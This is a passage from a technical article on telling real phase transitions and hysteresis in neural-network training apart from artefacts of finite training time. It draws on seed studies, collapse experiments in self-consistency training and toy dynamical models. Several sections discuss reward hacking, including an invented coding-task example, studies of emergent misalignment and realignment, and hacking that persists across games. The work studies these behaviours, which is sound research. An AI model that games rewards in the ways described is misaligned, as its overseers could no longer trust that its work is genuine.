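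In experiments on simple sums, Ootani also varied the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. The table shows the success rates, including those with the cutoff raised to 80 per cent.

| Weight decay | Success rate, 70% cutoff | Success rate, 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The peak stays at 0.1 when the cutoff changes, but the first two settings swap order. The paper reports ten seeds for each setting, but ten runs cannot produce a rate of 27 or 17 per cent, so the results at 0.01 must come from a larger set. Two larger samples from Ootani's other experiments support the rise towards the peak, with 81 of 300 runs succeeding at 0.01 and 86 of 100 at 0.1.

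Those experiments tested whether a seed determines the outcome. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Ootani changed the order by running the same 300 seeds on one processor thread and on four. The number of successes changed little, from 74 to 81, but 49 seeds switched between success and failure. Accuracy fell from 80 per cent to zero for seed 57 and rose from 25 to 100 per cent for seed 132.

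Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome of 19 seeds out of 100, again with almost no effect on the total (86 against 85). If the outcomes on the two devices had been unrelated, about 25 seeds would have changed. Near a boundary, rerunning an old seed on different hardware can therefore be almost as random as running a new one. Ootani's early comparisons had suggested that more threads cut the success rate from 95 to 55 per cent and that a graphics processor cut it to 45 per cent. Both effects disappeared when Ootani used more seeds and ran the same ones in each setup.

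The success rates still depend on the 1,500-epoch limit on training. In ten runs at a weight decay of 0.1, accuracy jumped between epochs 320 and 760. Some of the runs that failed at lower weight decay may have needed longer.

### What an average over seeds can hide

An average hacking rate of 50 per cent can come from two different groups of runs. Every run may hack about half the time, or half the runs may hack constantly and the rest never. As the dose rises, every run in the first group hacks more often, while in the second group each run still hacks either constantly or never, and only the proportion that hack changes. A team that tests one model from the second group could find no hacking, then use the same recipe to train another that hacks constantly.

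Zhao and colleagues found both patterns in small models that turn statements into questions. The models could learn the correct grammatical rule or a shortcut based on word order. When 90 per cent of the training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero.

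The researchers also varied the share of sentences that favoured the grammatical rule, training 80 seeds at each share. Average accuracy jumped from near zero to 80 per cent when the share reached 10 per cent, but at that share some seeds scored zero and others 80 to 100 per cent. Even when every sentence favoured the grammatical rule, some seeds learned the shortcut. The jump in the average therefore reflects a large change in the odds of a seed learning the rule, but no share tested guaranteed that it would.

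A gradual change in the odds that a training run succeeds can also look like a sudden change in ability. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of each size of model to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of copies scoring above 20 per cent rose gradually, except between two layers and three, where successful copies appeared suddenly. The researchers interpret this step as the minimum capacity for the task, which is well below the size at which most copies succeed.

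More seeds do not help if the team reduces them to a majority label. Suppose the share of high runs rises from 40 to 60 per cent between two doses. With three seeds, the chance that most are high rises from 35 to 65 per cent. With 101 seeds, it rises from about 2 to 98 per cent, so the extra data makes a modest change look abrupt. It is better to report the share itself and plot every run. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) uses majority labels for its main map but shows the share of successful seeds beside it.

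### Two stable outcomes or two onset times

Two clusters of final scores at one horizon may be two stable outcomes, meaning the system is bistable at that dose. They may also come from a single process that starts at different times in different runs. Under the barrier law, every run eventually escapes into hacking, but at any moment some have escaped and others are still clean. A histogram of final scores looks the same in both cases.

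*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) illustrates both the problem and the use of confirmatory seeds. The experiment tested whether a model of a simulated system would pick up a hidden parameter from how the system responds over time. A few early runs seemed to split, so Vakalis froze the design, excluded those runs and trained 20 new ones. After 16,000 steps, nine had passed the cutoff, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 23 to 68 per cent for the true rate. No run fell in the band that Vakalis had defined in advance around the cutoff.

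None of the same 20 runs had passed after 4,000 steps, so nine moved from the low group to the high group as training continued. The other 11 might also have moved with more training. Vakalis does not claim that there is a phase transition or that there are exactly two stable outcomes.

Training the 11 low runs for longer would help to decide. If each has the same 45 per cent chance of passing in the next 16,000 steps, the chance that all 11 stay low is 0.55¹¹, or 0.14 per cent, so this explanation would be hard to defend if none passed. With only three low runs, the chance that all stay low would be 17 per cent. The extension should be longer than 16,000 steps, because seeds may differ in speed and the runs that remain low are likely to be the slow ones.

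How the low runs' scores change during training gives an earlier clue about whether more training would help. *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) describes a toy model in which seven of 15 seeds passed a cutoff within 15 epochs. Of the other eight, seven had already peaked below the cutoff and were level or falling, and one was still rising. A falling score is some evidence that more training would not help, but a level score is weaker evidence because accuracy in grokking also stays level before it jumps.

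### Two outcomes in an 8B agent

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a split in a much larger model, Qwen3-8B. Wang trained the model by reinforcement learning to carry out household tasks in a text game, and added a second objective of predicting what the game would show next. Three runs used this method at full strength for 150 steps.

| Seed | During training | At the end |
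|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fell to zero success by step 20 and stayed there for 27 evaluations | 0% |
| 42 | Scored zero at three evaluations, from step 20 to step 30, then recovered | 85% in the final test |
| 96 | Rose to 72%, then collapsed at about step 85 | 0% |

At step 30, seeds 0 and 42 would have counted as collapsed and seed 96 as healthy. By the end, seed 42 had recovered and seed 96 had collapsed. A team that extended only the runs that looked collapsed would have missed the collapse of seed 96, so teams should extend some of the healthy-looking runs too.

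Wang calls the recipe bistable at this size. Three further runs all stayed healthy. One halved the strength of the prediction objective, one used shuffled predictions as targets, and one changed only the prompt. The half-strength run used seed 0, which had collapsed at full strength. This single run is not enough to establish a threshold between half and full strength, since seed 42 also ended healthy at full strength.

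The six runs come from four different recipes, so they cannot establish the collapse rate for any one recipe. Two collapses in three runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent. Wang says that six "occupancy samples", meaning runs that show which state the model ended in, support only a structural hypothesis. The evidence that seed 0 was stuck is stronger than the evidence for how often runs get stuck. Seed 0 stayed at zero for 130 steps, although it might still have recovered later.

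### What fresh seeds cannot settle

Fresh seeds can confirm that a curve is reproducible, but a finite-time crossover is reproducible too. In model A, every new set of seeds trained for 1,000 steps will put the midpoint near 0.46, although the model has no critical dose. Fresh seeds also repeat any flaw in the design. In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict the flight of small drones, ten exploratory seeds showed a large gap between two training methods. An audit then found that the two groups did not have comparable flight recordings. The researchers corrected the comparison before committing to a plan for 20 new seeds. If they had only added seeds, they would probably have found the same gap again.

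A precise boundary between networks that generalise and networks that don't can still move with longer training. Kataria's grokking study tested 384 settings, almost all with a single seed, and proposed a critical weight decay of about 1, below which networks fail to generalise "regardless of training duration". But every run was capped at 150,000 steps, and some networks with a weight decay of 0.1 did generalise within that limit.

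In Kataria's fitted law, the time to generalise is proportional to the weight decay to the power −0.64, so reducing the weight decay from 1 to 0.1 makes generalisation take 4.4 times as long. A network that needs 40,000 steps at the higher value would need about 175,000 at the lower one, and would count as a failure if training stopped at 150,000. Running a hundred seeds per setting to 150,000 steps would locate the boundary at that horizon very accurately, but wouldn't show whether it persists with longer training. To test that, a team could fix two horizons in advance, such as 150,000 and 600,000 steps, and run the confirmatory seeds to the longer one.

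## Testing for hysteresis from clean and enriched starts

At some doses, training may have a second stable outcome that is reached only from models that already show the behaviour. Runs that start from a clean model would miss it. In the invented example of programming tasks, the run with 4 per cent exploitable tasks ended with a hacking rate of 3 per cent, and the run with 16 per cent ended at 90 per cent. Suppose the team then continues training the 16 per cent model at 4 per cent. If its hacking rate falls to that of the clean run, its history made no lasting difference. If the rate stays near 90 per cent however long training continues, the system is bistable at that dose, and cutting the dose to 4 per cent will not remove the hacking once a model has learned it.

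### Two protocols

The *two-start test* uses separate runs:

1. Choose several doses in and around the steep part of the dose-response curve.
2. Prepare a clean start and an enriched start, and measure the behaviour in both.
3. At each dose, train a copy of each start under identical conditions.
4. Continue until both outcomes stop changing, then train for longer to check.
5. Repeat with fresh seeds, and plot both final outcomes against dose.

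The *ramp test* uses one model for all the doses. The team trains a clean model at the lowest dose until it settles, then raises the dose one step at a time, continuing from the same weights. After the highest dose, the team lowers the dose through the same steps. If the outcomes on the way down differ from those on the way up, the curve forms a loop.

The earlier equation for a discontinuous transition, dx/dt = (d − d_c)x + x² − x³, shows what both tests should find. Between d_c − 1/4 and d_c, an unstable state separates the clean state from the high one. It lies at

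x = (1 − √(1 + 4(d − d_c)))/2

A run that starts below this value returns to zero, and a run that starts above it climbs to the high state. With d_c = 0.5, the outcomes are:

| Dose | Clean start ends at | Enriched start (x = 1) ends at | Weakest enriched start that stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.09 | 1.09 | Any trace |

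As the dose slowly rises and then falls, the outcomes follow the clean column on the way up and the enriched column on the way down. A team whose enriched start had only x = 0.2 would find both outcomes at a dose of 0.4 but miss the second at 0.3. The enriched start should therefore show the behaviour about as strongly as the highest-dose runs do.

Ramping the dose up produces the enriched model, which saves work. But the model has trained for much longer on the way down than on the way up, and Dong found that long training can slow the learning of a new capability. A ramp that changes the dose faster than the model can adjust will also produce a loop, even if every dose has only one stable outcome.

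### Making and matching the starts

Ideally, the two starts differ only in the behaviour being tested. Both runs need the same examples in the same order, because differences in the data can easily distort a test of recovery. In *An Emergent Mirage*, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

The optimiser also stores information from earlier updates. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each update. If one start keeps these averages and the other does not, their first updates will differ in size. Resetting the optimiser for both starts avoids this.

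Both runs need the same constant learning rate and batch size, because these settings affect how easily random fluctuations move a run from one stable state to another. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes grokking to such escapes and finds that the waiting time depends exponentially on such settings. Even a modest mismatch between the runs could make one run's state look permanent and the other's temporary.

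The team should measure training time from the start of the test dose. Since the enriched model has already had extra training by then, the team can give the clean model the same amount of extra training on data that do not teach the behaviour.

One way to make an enriched start is to train at a high dose until the behaviour takes hold, which resembles the practical case in which a team discovers a problem and then cuts the dose. Another is to fine-tune on demonstrations of the behaviour, which is quicker but may teach a version that the dose would not produce.

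An enriched start can also be too extreme. If a model hacks in 99.9 per cent of its answers to the exploitable tasks, only 0.8 per cent of groups of eight contain an answer that is not a hack. Under GRPO, the model may then keep hacking because it gets almost no learning signal, which looks like a stable state.

### What two outcomes imply

If clean and enriched starts reach different outcomes at the same dose and the difference lasts, training has at least two stable states at that dose. If both starts also end clean at low doses and with the behaviour at high doses, each state must disappear or become unstable somewhere in between, in the simplest case at a fold. A run in that state must then move to the other, which is some distance away, so the long-run outcome jumps. A finite-time crossover has only one long-run outcome at each dose, so it cannot produce this pattern. Lasting hysteresis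 is therefore much stronger evidence of a transition than a steep curve.

The condition about low and high doses matters, because a continuous transition can also produce two outcomes. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, studies a network layer made of two sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses between them. Each choice raises the chosen expert's score, while all scores decay. The difference between the scores, y, changes as

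dy/dt = a · tanh(y/2T) − γy + h

where a is the strength of the reinforcement, T the temperature of the choice, γ the rate of decay and h an outside preference for one expert.

When a is the dose and h = 0, the router balances the two experts up to a = 2γT. Above that, two unequal states branch off continuously from the balanced one, and the start determines which expert dominates. When a is fixed above 2γT and h is the dose, each state persists under some bias towards the other expert, then disappears at a fold. With γ = T = 1 and a = 4, the folds are at h = −1.07 and h = 1.07, and ramping h slowly back and forth past both traces a full hysteresis loop. Plotting the gap between runs from the two starts against dose distinguishes the two cases, because the gap shrinks smoothly to zero at a continuous split but closes abruptly at a fold.

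Tests often compare only some of the possible starts. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) varied a penalty on large weights that, when strong enough, pushes all the weights to zero. A two-layer network carried from one penalty to the next stayed accurate up to a higher penalty than networks initialised afresh at each value. This is evidence of hysteresis, but a freshly initialised network can end up in either state, so the comparison does not locate both ends of the bistable range.

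If the starts agree, a transition may still exist, because a continuous one can have a single stable outcome at every dose. Agreement is also evidence only about the doses tested. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) reports this kind of agreement for networks that reconstruct flames from laser measurements. The researchers trained groups of ten networks with a regularisation weight of 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁶, then switched both groups to 10⁻⁸ halfway through. Both soon followed the same path as networks trained at 10⁻⁸ throughout. This is good evidence for a single outcome at 10⁻⁸, but little evidence about other weights.

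### A worked example with ten answers

The most detailed test of this kind is in Hwang and Hwang's *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, which is about *self-consistency training*. A model samples several answers to a question that has no answer key, and is rewarded for answers that agree with the others. Common answers become more common until the model *collapses*, giving one answer almost every time, whether or not it is right. To prevent this, the researchers add an exploration term that pushes the model to spread probability over many answers, with a coefficient c.

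Here the dose is c and the behaviour is collapse. The clean start is a model with spread-out answers, and the enriched start is a model that has already collapsed. Exploration suppresses collapse, so collapse appears when c is low.

Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i out of n, and let S be the sum of all the squared probabilities. In the simplest version, an answer's reward is its own probability, so the average reward is S. Exploration pulls every probability towards 1/n, and the logit of answer i changes as

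dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others have y = (1 − M)/(n − 1) each. Subtracting the equation for a trailing answer from the one for the leader gives

d/dt ln(M/y) = (M − y) · [(n/(n − 1)) · M(1 − M) − c]

Since M is larger than y, the bracket determines whether the lead grows or shrinks. For n = 10, its first term is 0.1 when all answers are equally likely, rises to 0.278 at M = 0.5, and falls to zero at M = 1.

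A *policy* is the set of probabilities with which a model gives its answers. When c is below 0.1, even the smallest lead of one answer over the others grows, and only collapsed policies are stable. When c is above 0.278, every lead shrinks, and only the evenly spread policy is stable. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting policy. If its most likely answer has probability M below one half, the policy avoids collapse only if c exceeds (n/(n − 1))M(1 − M). If M is one half or more, c must exceed 0.278.

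| c | A start collapses if its leading answer holds more than | Leading answer's share after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.123 | 0.877 |
| 0.15 | 0.161 | 0.839 |
| 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.765 |
| 0.25 | 0.342 | 0.658 |

At c = 0.15, a start with M = 0.12 stays spread out because it needs a coefficient of only 0.117 to do so. A start with M = 0.20 needs 0.178, so it collapses. Preventing collapse therefore takes the smallest coefficient early in training, before any answer has built up a lead.

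### Both starts in a small network

Hwang and Hwang first tested the theory on a small network that chooses among 256 ordered actions in each of 32 situations. Exploration spread probability over neighbouring actions, which put the theoretical boundaries at 0.143 and 0.283. They made the broad start by training the network to imitate broad distributions. To make the collapsed start, they trained the broad network without exploration for about 50 steps, until the most likely action had an average probability above 0.95.

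They then trained from both starts for 6,000 steps with each of two optimisers, AdamW (a version of Adam) and SGD (plain gradient descent). The table shows the percentage of situations that were collapsed at the end, averaged over two seeds.

| c | AdamW, broad start | AdamW, collapsed start | SGD, broad start | SGD, collapsed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.16 | 100 | 100 | 22 | 84 |
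| 0.18 | 62 | 100 | 0 | 91 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 83 |
| 0.24 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 62 |
| 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For c between 0.20 and 0.26, most situations kept the state they started in under both optimisers. The final states also matched the theory. At c = 0.22 under AdamW, the most likely action had an average probability of 0.050 from the broad start and 0.729 from the collapsed start, and the theory predicted 0.045 and 0.731. This agreement makes it unlikely that the runs had only stalled and would have reached a shared outcome with more training.

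SGD lost some of the collapsed states that should have been stable. In one seed, up to 56 per cent of them disappeared within the first 1,000 steps, probably because the first updates from such an extreme start overshot.

An earlier sweep shows how a coarse grid can hide a bistable range. It used narrower smoothing, for which the theoretical range is 0.287 to 0.342. In 288 runs, both starts switched at the same grid value, c = 1. A finer sweep of 168 runs placed both switches between 0.3 and 0.4, but its grid was still too coarse to separate them.

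### Single-letter answers from a language model

The second set of experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on 64 exam questions with ten options each. The model answered with a single letter, so the researchers could calculate its policy exactly. They sampled groups of 16 answers, which lowers the theoretical boundaries to 0.0875 and 0.243. They produced the collapsed start by training without exploration and the broad start by training with c = 1, each within 10 steps.

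In the first seed, after 300 steps at fixed coefficients, the results from the starts differed clearly only at c = 0.14, where no question from the broad start had collapsed and every question from the collapsed start remained collapsed. At c = 0.18, 88 per cent of the questions from the collapsed start had recovered, although the theory predicts that collapse is stable up to c = 0.243. They may have recovered early because they shared the model's trainable parameters, whereas the theory treats each question separately.

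Inside the bistable range, whether collapsed starts recovered depended on the learning rate. At c = 0.18, they stayed collapsed in all three seeds at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ but recovered in all three at 10⁻⁴. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, they recovered at c = 0.14 or below.

The broad start was also unpredictable near the boundary. At c = 0.14, it collapsed in six of seven runs across the three learning rates. Some looked healthy for as long as 280 steps before collapsing, so other runs that still looked healthy at step 300 might have collapsed with more training.

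For the ramp test, Hwang and Hwang raised c from 0.14 to 0.30 for a collapsed model and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.06 for a separate broad model, over 900 steps at the lowest learning rate. The collapsed model recovered at c = 0.243 in three seeds and at 0.240 in the fourth, almost exactly at the theoretical fold. The broad model collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119, somewhat above the lower boundary. The loop was therefore 0.12 to 0.14 wide, compared with 0.156 in theory.

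### Why some thresholds moved with the optimiser

A policy is stationary when the push from the reward balances the pull from exploration. Multiplying both by the same factor changes the speed of training but not the balance. Hwang and Hwang call the steps between the reward and the weights the *path of the reward*. These steps are the gradient calculation, the optimiser's scaling and, in GRPO, the division of each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If exploration passes through all these steps with the reward, the boundaries don't move.

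In the small network, with exploration in the loss, the coefficient needed to prevent collapse was 0.300, 0.304 and 0.297 at SGD learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. When the same smoothing was applied as a separate step with its own fixed learning rate, the coefficient rose from 0.095 to 0.287 to 0.892. A higher SGD learning rate then strengthened only the reward updates, so the exploration coefficient had to grow in proportion.

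GRPO's division can do more than move a threshold, because the standard deviation changes with the policy. When the researchers divided only the reward in the small network, the bistable range vanished. The average probability of the most likely action fell smoothly from 0.59 at c = 1 to 0.06 at c = 6, and in four seeds the two starts ended within 0.024 of each other at every coefficient. The researchers' cutoff for collapse made this gradual change look like a threshold, with the share of situations above the cutoff falling from at least 72 per cent at c = 2.5 to at most 3 per cent at c = 3. When they divided exploration as well, the two outcomes returned.

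The optimiser can also change a run's outcome without moving the boundaries. The researchers started every situation at the broad equilibrium with c = 0.16, inside the bistable range. All of them collapsed under AdamW, but none did under SGD. The gradient near that equilibrium is small and mostly noise. SGD therefore takes small steps, but AdamW rescales its steps to roughly the size of the learning rate, so the noise can push the policy out of its stable state.

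AdamW escaped less often when each situation had 256 samples instead of 64, as expected if noise causes the escapes. The escapes also came early. In a run from the ordinary broad start at c = 0.18, training four times as long raised the collapsed share only from 78 to 84 per cent.

### Free-form answers and a bonus for rarity

The third setting, the closest to practice, used *test-time reinforcement learning*. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote full solutions to 128 mathematics problems, and each solution earned reward when its final answer was the most common one in its group of eight. To encourage exploration, the researchers added a bonus of −c·ln(N/G) to each answer, where N is how many of the group's G samples gave that answer.

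Near collapse, an informative group contains G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one different answer. The leading answer earns a reward of 1, but the other answer's bonus is larger by c·ln(G − 1). The rare answer therefore becomes more likely if c exceeds 1/ln(G − 1), which is 0.514 for groups of eight.

If the bonus is added after GRPO's division, it must outweigh a reward gap that the division has enlarged by a factor of G/√(G − 1), about 3. A collapsed model then needs a bonus coefficient of 1.55 to recover. A broad model needs only about 1.38 to stay broad, because the division enlarges the gap less when answers are varied. Between 1.38 and 1.55, whether the model ends up collapsed or broad should depend on which state it started in.

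Among problems whose answers were varied at first and still in the required format, 66 to 79 per cent had collapsed after 200 steps without the exploration bonus. The table shows the results with the bonus.

| Where the bonus enters | Coefficient | Problems collapsed at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the division | 0.45 | 55–76% (three seeds) |
| Before the division | 0.6 | 0–2% (six seeds) |
| After the division | 0.6 | 62–77% (five seeds) |
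| After the division | 1.2 | 36–57% (three seeds) |
| After the division | 1.45 | 10–16% (three seeds) |
| After the division | 1.8 | 0% (two seeds; a third stopped giving usable answers) |

Both thresholds match the theoretical predictions. However, preventing collapse made single answers less accurate. With a coefficient of 0.6 before the division, 37 per cent were right, compared with 48 per cent without exploration. But the share of problems on which at least one of 32 samples was right rose from 56 to 71 per cent.

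The scan had no runs that started from a collapsed state, so it measures whether collapse is prevented, not whether there is hysteresis. It also ran for only 200 steps, which Hwang and Hwang acknowledge is too short to distinguish a stable state from a slow collapse. At a coefficient of 1.45, the collapsed share of the problems predicted to stay broad was still rising, from between 1 and 5 per cent at step 100 to between 11 and 13 per cent at step 200.

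They did test both starts with this bonus in the single-letter experiment. With groups of 16 and a coefficient of 1.34 after the division, the broad start avoided collapse and the collapsed start stayed collapsed, in both seeds. In the collapsed start, all the other letters together had a probability of about 2 in 100 million on a typical question. Most questions never produced a second letter and so gave no learning signal of their own. The collapsed start was not permanently stuck, though, because it recovered within 100 steps at a coefficient of 1.91.

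### The replication with new seeds

Hwang and Hwang repeated the main experiments with new seeds and the same code, settings and criteria. In the small network and the single-letter test, 132 runs used coefficients outside the bistable range, where theory allows only one kind of outcome. None violated the predictions, even at a coefficient 0.5 per cent above the upper boundary. Half of these checks were easy to pass because the run only had to stay in its starting state, whether broad or collapsed, while the other half required the run to leave it.

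Ramps through the bistable range gave different results from seed to seed. When the researchers rewarded the most common letter and divided only the reward, the first seed recovered and collapsed at almost the same coefficient (1.39 and 1.40), so it showed no loop. Three other seeds showed loops between 0.26 and 0.39 wide. A team that ran only the first seed would have concluded that there was no hysteresis.

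For the free-form problems, three new seeds in each condition showed the same contrast. A bonus of 0.6 prevented collapse when it was added before the division, but not when it was added afterward.

### Reward hacking and misalignment

Few if any published experiments apply the two-start test to reward hacking or misalignment. Research on hacking during training often focuses on when it begins, which *SimHack* predicts, rather than on whether a model that already hacks would stop at a dose at which a clean model would not start hacking.

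Several studies do start from a misaligned model, but they then remove all the data that caused the misalignment. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on misaligned responses and then on harmless ones, misalignment fell sharply within a few steps of the second stage, however long the first had lasted. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes a similar sequence in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where realignment reversed the harmfulness partly in some cases and fully in others.

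These experiments test recovery at a dose of zero, which may lie below any bistable range. In the example with d_c = 0.5, an enriched model recovers fully at zero but stays high at 0.3, where a clean model stays clean. So quick recovery on harmless data does not show that reducing the harmful share without eliminating it would be enough. Partial recovery is also ambiguous because it may reflect a second stable state or too little retraining.

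The arithmetic puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues comes closer to a hysteresis test, because they gave models with different amounts of prior tampering the same reinforcement learning. If the lower plateaus of the two Qwen models persisted with longer training, that would be evidence that the start has a lasting effect. However, all three starts were enriched, and the experiment never varied the share of exploitable tasks.

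Hacking can also persist without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had AI models play ten word games in a row with a memory of earlier games. Three of the models hacked, and after first doing so, each almost always hacked again. But the weights never changed, and a model that has found a loophole can reuse it, so this persistence is not evidence of two stable outcomes of training.

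A direct test would train a clean model and a hacking model on the same mixture of exploitable and sound tasks. The test is most informative when the share of exploitable tasks is as high as it can be without the clean model starting to hack. If hacking is a second stable state, the hacking model should keep hacking at that share, even if it would stop when trained only on sound tasks.

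## When slow relaxation imitates hysteresis

The two-start test and the ramp test compare long-run outcomes, so they work only if the runs have settled. While a run is still changing, its outcome depends partly on where it started, so runs from clean and enriched starts can end far apart even at a dose with only one stable outcome. Noise in training can cause the opposite mistake by carrying runs out of a stable state and closing a real hysteresis loop.

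### A false loop in model B

Model B has a critical dose of 0.2 but no bistable range, so the start does not affect the long-run outcome. Suppose a team runs the two-start test on it, with a clean start that hacks in 1 per cent of responses and an enriched start that hacks in 99 per cent. The log-odds of hacking begin at −L and +L, where L = 4.6, and both change by s(d − d_c)T during the run. The midpoint is at d_c + L/(sT) for the clean start and d_c − L/(sT) for the enriched start, a gap of 2L/(sT).

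| Horizon (steps) | Midpoint, clean start | Midpoint, enriched start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.66 | −0.26 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.315 | 0.085 | 0.23 |
| 16,000 | 0.229 | 0.171 | 0.057 |

The dose can't be negative, so after 1,000 steps the enriched start still has a high hacking rate at every dose the team could try. Even with no exploitable tasks, it hacks in 93 per cent of its responses. At a dose of 0.3, the clean start ends with a hacking rate of 2.7 per cent and the enriched start with 99.6 per cent. The team could easily report that the system is bistable from zero to 0.66.

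In model A, which has no critical dose, nothing pushes the behaviour down, so the high state is the only stable outcome at any dose above zero. An enriched start stays high at every dose and horizon, while a clean start at a low dose has not yet had time to rise. The apparent bistable range runs from zero to the clean start's midpoint, which falls from 0.46 after 1,000 steps to 0.029 after 16,000.

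At a dose of exactly zero, the hacking rate in model A stays wherever it starts. Hacking could similarly persist in reinforcement learning if a team removes every exploitable task and the remaining tasks neither reward nor penalise the habits behind it. A small disturbance can distinguish this from a stable state. If the team lowers the rate from 99 to 90 per cent by other means and then resumes training, the rate will rise again if the original state was stable, but will stay at 90 in model A at zero dose.

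### Longer runs

The remedy is to repeat the two-start test with longer runs and see what value the gap approaches. For comparison, the table includes the earlier equation for a discontinuous transition, dx/dt = (d − d_c)x + x² − x³, which is bistable over a range of doses 0.25 wide. It gives the gap between runs that start at x = 0.01 and x = 1, with x = 0.5 as the halfway level. The shortest run lasts 1,000 steps in model B and 25 units of time in the bistable equation.

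| Length of the runs | Gap in model B | Gap in the bistable equation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 4 times as long | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 16 times as long | 0.057 | 0.24 |

The false loop starts out wider than the real one, and at the second horizon the two are almost the same width. Both shrink, so a shrinking gap does not by itself show that a loop is false. The curve used earlier to extrapolate midpoints also works for gaps, and here it gives limits of zero and 0.24. (The second limit is slightly below 0.25 because the clean start already has a trace of the behaviour.)

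### Slower ramps

In a ramp test, the equivalent remedy is to change the dose more slowly, but this can fail. Suppose the dose in model B rises steadily from 0 to 1 over N steps, starting with a hacking rate of 1 per cent. Adding up the changes in log-odds along the way shows that the rate reaches one half at a dose of

d_up = d_c + √(d_c² + 2L/(sN))

As N grows, this approaches 2d_c, or 0.4, instead of the true critical dose, d_c = 0.2. The log-odds fall while the dose is below d_c, and they have to climb back by the same amount before the behaviour can spread. A slower ramp gives them more time both to fall and to climb, so it doesn't remove the delay. When the dose is ramped back down from 1, the behaviour never falls to one half, so the loop stays open however slow the ramp is.

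Mathematicians call this a delayed loss of stability. *Memory Effects and Scaling Laws in Slowly Driven Systems* shows that the delay produces hysteresis and gives the general condition for it to end, which is that the growth after the threshold has cancelled the decay before it. *Slow passage through a transcritical bifurcation in piecewise linear differential systems* (2023) studies the delay where two states exchange stability, as they do in model B. Where a steady state instead gives way to oscillation, *On Maximal Delay of Stability Loss for Dynamical Bifurcations* (Neishtadt, 2026) describes a delay that is unavoidable in sufficiently smooth systems and does not shrink to zero as the ramp slows.

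A real model's behavior is unlikely to depend so exactly on its past. With a ramp of 100,000 steps, model B's hacking rate at the critical dose is about 2 in 100 billion, and small random changes during training would swamp a rate that low. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) examines this effect in a neural network swept slowly past the point where training becomes unstable. Without noise, the delay depends mainly on where the sweep began, not on its speed. With noise, the starting point no longer matters, and faster sweeps have longer delays.

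A crude way to include noise in model B is to keep the hacking rate between 1 and 99 per cent. The two midpoints are then d_c ± √(2L/(sN)).

| Steps to raise the dose from 0 to 1 | Midpoint going up, no noise | Midpoint going up, with limits | Midpoint going down, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 | None (stays high) |
| 100,000 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

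With these limits the loop closes, but slowly. Halving its width takes four times as many steps, compared with twice as many in the two-start test. The two-start test also prevents delay from building up from one dose to the next, because each dose gets a fresh copy of the same saved model. In a ramp, a team may find no hacks in a thousand responses and think the model has settled while the log-odds are still falling.

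Slowing a very fast ramp can also enlarge a loop caused purely by slow relaxation. *How Memristors Work* (2026), a tutorial on electronic components whose resistance depends on their past, calculates that such a loop is largest at an intermediate sweep speed, about 150 volts per second in its example. The loop vanishes in slow sweeps because the component keeps up with the voltage, and in fast sweeps because the component hardly changes. A team that slows a very fast ramp may see this loop grow and take the growth as confirmation of hysteresis, so it needs to keep slowing the ramp until the trend is clear.

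### Loops in evolution and in a shared power supply

An evolution simulation in *Evolutionary Hysteresis* (Piszkin and Vural, 2025) shows how convincing a false hysteresis loop can be. The simulated population has two genes, each with two variants, and selection alternately favours one pair of variants and the other. A parameter J sets how unfit the mixed pairs are. When J is large enough, the population must cross a fitness valley to get from one favoured pair to the other, and two states can be stable at once.

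With J = 0 there is no valley and only one stable state. A loop still appeared when the cycling frequency equaled the mutation rate, but not when it was a hundredth of that rate. Piszkin and Vural's two-state theory fitted the fast-cycling results well, but the fit gave a positive value of J although the true value was zero. A good fit to a bistable model is therefore no evidence of bistability if all the data come from one fast sweep. With J = 0.2, the loop remained even when selection stayed constant for 1,000 generations at each step.

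The same study reports loops in nature. In a lake bacterium, 65 per cent of the gene variants that rise and fall with the seasons followed different paths as the water warmed and as it cooled. Because the seasons change at only one speed, the data cannot show whether these loops come from interactions between genes or from a population that lags behind the temperature.

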